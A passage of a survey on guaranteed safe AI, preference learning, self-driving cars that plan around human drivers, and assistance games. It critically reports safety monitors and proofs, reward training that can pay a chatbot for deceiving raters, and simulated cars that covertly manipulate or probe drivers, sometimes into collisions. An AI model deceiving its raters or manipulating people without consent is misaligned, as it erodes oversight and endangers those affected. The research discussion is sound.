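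His favourite target was a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for provably safe DNA synthesis machines. As he read it, a machine would have to prove that a given sequence is harmless to humans, which he said would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro has since answered that they meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. This is far more plausible to prove, but the proof wouldn't cover the board's judgement about which sequences are safe.

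Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, gave the fullest defence of it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She mainly argues that a model can be vague and still be correct. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees is no use for predicting the temperature, but it is enough to prove that nothing boils. The critic Andrew Dickson held that predicting a virus's harm would take a simulation of the whole body. Ammann applies the same idea in reply, arguing that to show a virus can't infect people, it is enough to show that none of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

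She also brings up Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose engineers couldn't model the soft rubber of the bat exactly and approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation had no certified error bound, as Ammann points out, though a monitor could detect when the ball stopped behaving as the model predicts. The example is fair evidence that rough models can be good enough for skill, but weaker evidence that they are good enough for safety, because a proof would need the missing bound.

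Dickson also thought the framework's advocates were promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the framework doesn't rely on this, because its specifications can allow for some probability of harm. One sceptic, who had turned down an offer to co-author the framework, complained more sharply under Ammann's post that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The car example suggests that the proof and the monitor are compatible, because the proof shows that Φ holds if the road gives enough grip, and the monitor checks whether it does. The word "guaranteed" causes the trouble because people hear it without the condition.

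The two sides disagree much less once the defenders say where they would use the method. Ammann thinks it suits electrical grids and supply chains but is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify formally. That is a large concession, because much of the current concern about AI involves systems that talk to people.

### When AI writes the proofs

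The idea now has cautious official backing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a priority, but warns that sound models of how AI systems affect the world "remain challenging to construct". The largest test has been Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple led at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency moved away from its original plan for one of the programme's three technical areas in late 2025 and put more into mathematical tools, then in 2026 shifted the main focus of its applications work towards cybersecurity.

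The reason for the first change is that proofs are becoming easier to produce. Writing one used to take months of specialist labour, even for modest programs. Ammann reported in early 2025 that the best success rate on a standard set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI systems have since written machine-checked proofs of research-level results. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes a toolkit that "fleets of AI agents" would use to produce formally verified software and other artefacts. Nobody has to trust the agents or understand their proofs, because a checking program rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this program can be a few hundred lines long.

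Verification looked like the bottleneck in 2016 but may soon be the easy part. The other two inputs have not become easier to the same degree. An AI system could prove in seconds that the car stops in time whenever b is at least 5.3, and a checker would confirm the proof, but the proof would not establish whether the road is icy or whether 2 metres was the right distance to require. AI may also help with specifications, by proposing them or by finding cases where two candidates conflict. Someone still has to decide which one people want, and no checker can confirm that choice. ARIA still lists as an open question how to widen the range of systems that researchers can model and specify.

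Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's code already describes most of what the program will do. In seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers have fully verified, the model and the real system are about as close as they ever get, but they still differ. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware, because the proofs depended on the hardware working as expected.

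## Learning what people want and predicting how they respond

A driver in the next lane reacts to what a self-driving car does. If the car treats her as a moving obstacle, it may wait a long time for a gap that she would have opened if it had started to merge. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan, 2016) therefore includes her reaction in the car's plan.

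### Planning around another driver's reaction

The method puts one optimisation inside another. For each plan u_R that the car might follow from the current state x, the inner optimisation predicts the driver's best response:

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H).

The outer one then picks the car's plan, taking that response into account:

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)).

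R_R is the car's reward function and R_H is the driver's. The researchers estimated R_H beforehand using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain recorded driving.

For example, suppose a driver behind the car wants to travel at 30 metres per second but also to match the car's speed, r. If her speed is h and her reward is −(h − 30)² − (h − r)², her best speed is halfway between 30 and r. The car's designers also want it to travel at 30, but they want it to slow her towards 20 as well, so they give it the reward −(r − 30)² − 4(h − 20)². A car that took her speed as fixed would drive at 30, and so would she. A car that predicted her response would slow to 20, which would bring her down to 25.

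In this example, her speed falls by half a metre per second for each metre per second that the car slows. Sadigh and colleagues calculate such rates directly from the second derivatives of R_H, so the program can improve a plan step by step, fast enough for nearly real-time use. To simplify the problem, they assume that the driver can foresee the car's plan over a short horizon and makes her best reply to it. In a full game, each side would have to guess at the other's guesses, which would take too much computation and poorly describe how people drive.

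Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the test with people, in which ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator. In the control condition, the car's reward covered ordinary aims such as speed and avoiding collisions. In the other condition, the team added a term for a particular effect on the driver. The car merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them left or right, and backed up slightly at a junction so that they would go first. Each effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The optimisation produced the backing up, which nobody had programmed as a signal.

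Real drivers in a simulator moved in the predicted direction but didn't match the model exactly, and they risked little by misjudging a gap. The study is good evidence that a car can influence people, but weak evidence that it can do so safely. The planner relies on the other driver braking, whereas a worst-case analysis would allow for a driver who never brakes. Sadigh later developed a way to search for small departures from the learned model that would cause a collision.

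### Probing and manipulation

One fixed R_H can't describe every driver. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) have the car infer what kind of driver it faces. The car estimates the probability that the driver is attentive, and earns extra reward for actions likely to reduce its uncertainty. So it edges into the driver's lane, or brakes slightly in front of them, and observes the response.

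In Sadigh's account of the user study, eight people drove either attentively or while playing a game on a phone. The car's estimated probability that the driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for the attentive drivers and 0.34 for the distracted ones. Probing separated the two groups better than passive observation did.

Probing is risky because it works by creating a small hazard. An attentive driver gets out of the way, and the car infers that a driver who doesn't is distracted. In the simulator, the car usually backed off at that point, but Sadigh reports that the reward function sometimes led it dangerously close to the other vehicle, and even into collisions.

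The same mathematics also applies no matter whose interests the influence serves. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later plain-language account of the work, gives the aim as safer outcomes, but the car pursues whatever R_R rewards. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) applies the method to traffic flow and acknowledges that such planning "can implicitly manipulate" human drivers. In a simulation for *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car brakes in front of a driver who wants to go fast, so that the driver will change lanes. Traffic as a whole may benefit, but the driver never agreed to be influenced and may not realise that the braking was deliberate.

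Dragan co-wrote an early response, *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), which warns that planners of this kind are making cars more aggressive and proposes adding courtesy to the car's objective. That seems a sensible minimum, since it makes the car weigh the inconvenience it causes. But the car still needs a good estimate of R_H to identify an inconvenience, and it still influences people without telling them.

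### Learning a reward function from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning needs demonstrations, and people can't always give good ones. Few people can steer a robot arm with seven joints, and a driver's own driving doesn't show how she would like her car to drive. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, again including Sastry and Seshia, asked people to compare two trajectories instead.

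The method scores each trajectory on a few features. In the driving experiments there were five: staying on the road, staying in lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, and the program has to learn the weights. It starts by treating all weights within a fixed range as equally likely, and assumes that the person is noisily rational, choosing A over B with probability

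1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A)).

Suppose only two sets of weights are possible, one for a person who likes speed and one for a person who likes caution, and each has probability 0.5. Trajectory A is fast and trajectory B is cautious. A person who likes speed gets 2 points more reward from A than from B and would choose A with probability 0.88. A person who likes caution gets 2 points less from A than from B and would choose A with probability 0.12. If the person chooses A, the probability that they like speed rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

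To choose a question, the program multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance that a person who fits it would give a particular answer, and adds up the results without rescaling them. The amount by which the total falls short of 1 is the "volume removed". Here an answer of A leaves 0.44 + 0.06 = 0.5, so either answer removes half. The program looks for the pair of trajectories whose less informative answer would remove the most, and half is the best possible score.

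The team tested this on simulated users whose true weights they knew. The learned weights came close to the true ones after 200 questions. The method beat a version that didn't optimise its questions and a version that picked them from a fixed list.

The test with real people was less conclusive. Each person answered ten questions, which adjusted a starting estimate of the weights that was the same for everyone. They preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered ones, but most ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limited features and simulator, and accepts that the study doesn't show that people can personalise a car this way. The common starting estimate may also have contributed, since ten answers can change it only by a limited amount.

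### Questions that teach the robot nothing

Now suppose the program shows the same fast trajectory twice. Both kinds of person choose at random, so either answer again removes half the volume, which is a perfect score. But it removes half from each hypothesis, so their relative probabilities don't change. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, including Sadigh, proved that identical options always achieve the maximum under this rule. They argue that the method had worked in practice because its imperfect search usually got stuck on other, more useful questions.

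Near-identical options are a problem too. In the paper's example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would rule out half the possibilities, but people can't tell the two speeds apart.

This also weakens the 2017 method's main guarantee. Ignoring errors from sampling and imperfect search, the method removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy if it is allowed about three times as many questions. A program that asked only about identical pairs would meet that standard and learn nothing. But the flaw may depend on the version of the method. Sadigh's thesis also gives a faster approximate formula for the update. If the program also uses that formula to score questions, an identical pair removes no volume.

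Bıyık and colleagues fix this by choosing questions that maximise information gain, which is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. In the two-person example, the program is completely unsure whether the user will pick A or B, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. Each kind of user has 0.53 bits, so the question yields 0.47 bits of information. When the trajectories are identical, the user is as unsure as the program, and the question yields nothing. The robot can also use this measure to stop asking when even the best question would yield too little information to justify the effort of answering it.

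In user studies with 15 people in simulations and 12 with a physical robot, participants found the new questions easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that robots still learned faster with information gain when users could answer "about equal", even though that option considerably helps the old rule. Information gain depends on a model of how people choose, so it will misjudge which questions are easy for someone whose answers don't fit that model.

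### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

People who work together often act to make their aims clear, instead of passively answering questions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell formalized this in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows. The game specifies the possible states and actions, how actions change the state, the possible objectives, and the reward and starting probability for each objective. A better-informed robot is more helpful, so the robot has a reason to learn the objective and the human has a reason to reveal it.

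The game is hard to solve because the robot needs a belief about the human's objective, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, and so on without end. The original paper avoided this by assuming that both players are perfectly rational and agree on their strategies beforehand. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), whose ten authors include Sastry and Dragan, replaced that assumption with a model from cognitive science in which the human is noisily rational. She chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the team's expected future reward after that action and β measures how reliably she picks good options.

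Their example is a kitchen in which the human wants soup but the robot starts out expecting salad, and she can't or won't tell it. Salad needs spinach and soup doesn't. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot gives soup a probability of 0.2, and that she would wait with probability 0.7 if she wanted soup and 0.1 if she wanted salad. The robot's new probability of soup is

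(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64.

The 0.7 and 0.1 are hard to work out because how often she waits depends on what waiting achieves, which depends on how the robot will interpret it. If the robot ignored her waiting, she would have less reason to wait. So the belief update and Q depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues solve for the two together, working backwards from the end of the task. At each step they look for a fixed point, where her behaviour and the robot's interpretation of it are consistent. The human is then "pedagogic", because she considers what her actions teach, and the robot is "pragmatic", because it interprets them with that in mind.

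A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. On that assumption, someone who wanted salad might also wait and leave the spinach to the robot. If waiting were equally likely for both dishes, the probability of soup would stay at 0.2. In the paper's example, the human acts the same way with either robot, but only the pragmatic robot infers what she wants.

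With four possible recipes and no initial preference among them, the simulated teams cooked the right meal this often:

| Simulated human | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

If one action gives the team a chance of success 0.5 higher than another, a human with β = 5 chooses it about 12 times as often, so the robot learns a lot from her choice. At β = 1, she chooses it only 1.6 times as often, so the robot learns little, and her mistakes can also spoil the meal.

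### How far the result goes

Fisac and colleagues conclude that "value alignment is possible not just in theory, but also in practice". The claim about practice is premature, because the humans were simulated and the robot's model of them was exactly right, including the value of β. The 97% therefore measures how well the method works when its main assumption is true. The paper cites evidence that people teach and interpret in this way, but it doesn't test whether they do so with a robot in a kitchen.

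Even two perfectly cooperative players can fail if they follow different conventions. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who presses a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. The human could press blue to ask for the blue object or for the red one, and either convention works if both players expect it. If each follows a different convention, the robot fetches the wrong object every time. People usually settle on the obvious pairing, and Fisac and colleagues leave it to later work to give robots the same ability.

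Computation also limits the method. It turns the game into a modified version of a standard problem of planning under uncertainty, which is intractable in general. The kitchen had three ingredients and at most four recipes. Describing a belief about four recipes takes three numbers, and describing one about ten takes nine, so a grid of beliefs grows in the same way as the grid of aircraft states did.

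Smitha Milli and Dragan raised a more basic worry in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), that a robot might assume the human is teaching when she is simply doing the task. They compared a "literal" robot, which is the best partner for a human who simply does the task, with a "pragmatic" robot designed for a human who teaches. A teaching human adapts her actions to the literal robot, so it does at least as well with her as with a human who isn't teaching. Its worst result therefore comes with the human who isn't teaching, and the pragmatic robot can't do better with that human because the literal robot is already her best partner. This means the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's. Experiments with human data supported the conclusion. If people really do teach, the pragmatic robot is still the better partner, but an engineer who doesn't know whether they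 do has good reason to choose the literal one.

Since 2017, researchers have learned to solve much larger CIRL games, now often called assistance games. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for building tasks in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan. In a user study, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to the usual practice of training chatbots on people's ratings, which can reward a system for deceiving the raters.

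A larger solver doesn't help when the person and the machine don't actually share a reward. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner may want to do well now, while a coach should care how well the learner will do alone. Their AI coach for drone racing sometimes withholds help so that the learner can make useful mistakes. In a simulator study with 33 people, it cut lap times by an average of 27.9% after 40 minutes of training, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. Most people would welcome this approach from a coach they had chosen. But the machine is still acting against what the learner wants at that moment, and the case for it depends on the learner having agreed to the longer-term goal.

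### Many learners at once

When several programs with different goals learn at the same time, each one changes the problem the others face as it learns. Eric Mazumdar, Lillian Ratliff and Sastry studied programs that each keep adjusting their choices in the direction that improves their own score. In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2020), they proved that such programs will almost always miss some Nash equilibria and can settle at points that aren't Nash equilibria.

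A small game illustrates the second problem. One player picks x to make x² + 2xy + y²/2 small, and the other picks y to make it large. If both adjust in small steps, they spiral in to x = y = 0 and stay there. Yet if x stayed at 0, the second player would do better with any other y, because the score would rise from 0 to y²/2. The second player doesn't move because the slope there is zero, and after a small nudge the first player's reaction brings both back. A group of learning systems that has settled may therefore not have reached a Nash equilibrium.

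That matters for incentives, because a designer often predicts people's behaviour by assuming an equilibrium. In *Social Game for Building Energy Efficiency* (2014), Ratliff, Sastry and colleagues studied office workers who voted on the lighting level and earned lottery points for saving energy. They estimated each worker's preferences from past votes, predicted the equilibrium under a given points scheme, and searched for a better scheme. This nested optimisation has the same structure as the self-driving car's, with the building manager in the car's role and the office workers in the driver's. If the workers are still learning when they vote, the manager may mistake a passing habit for a preference and set the wrong incentive.
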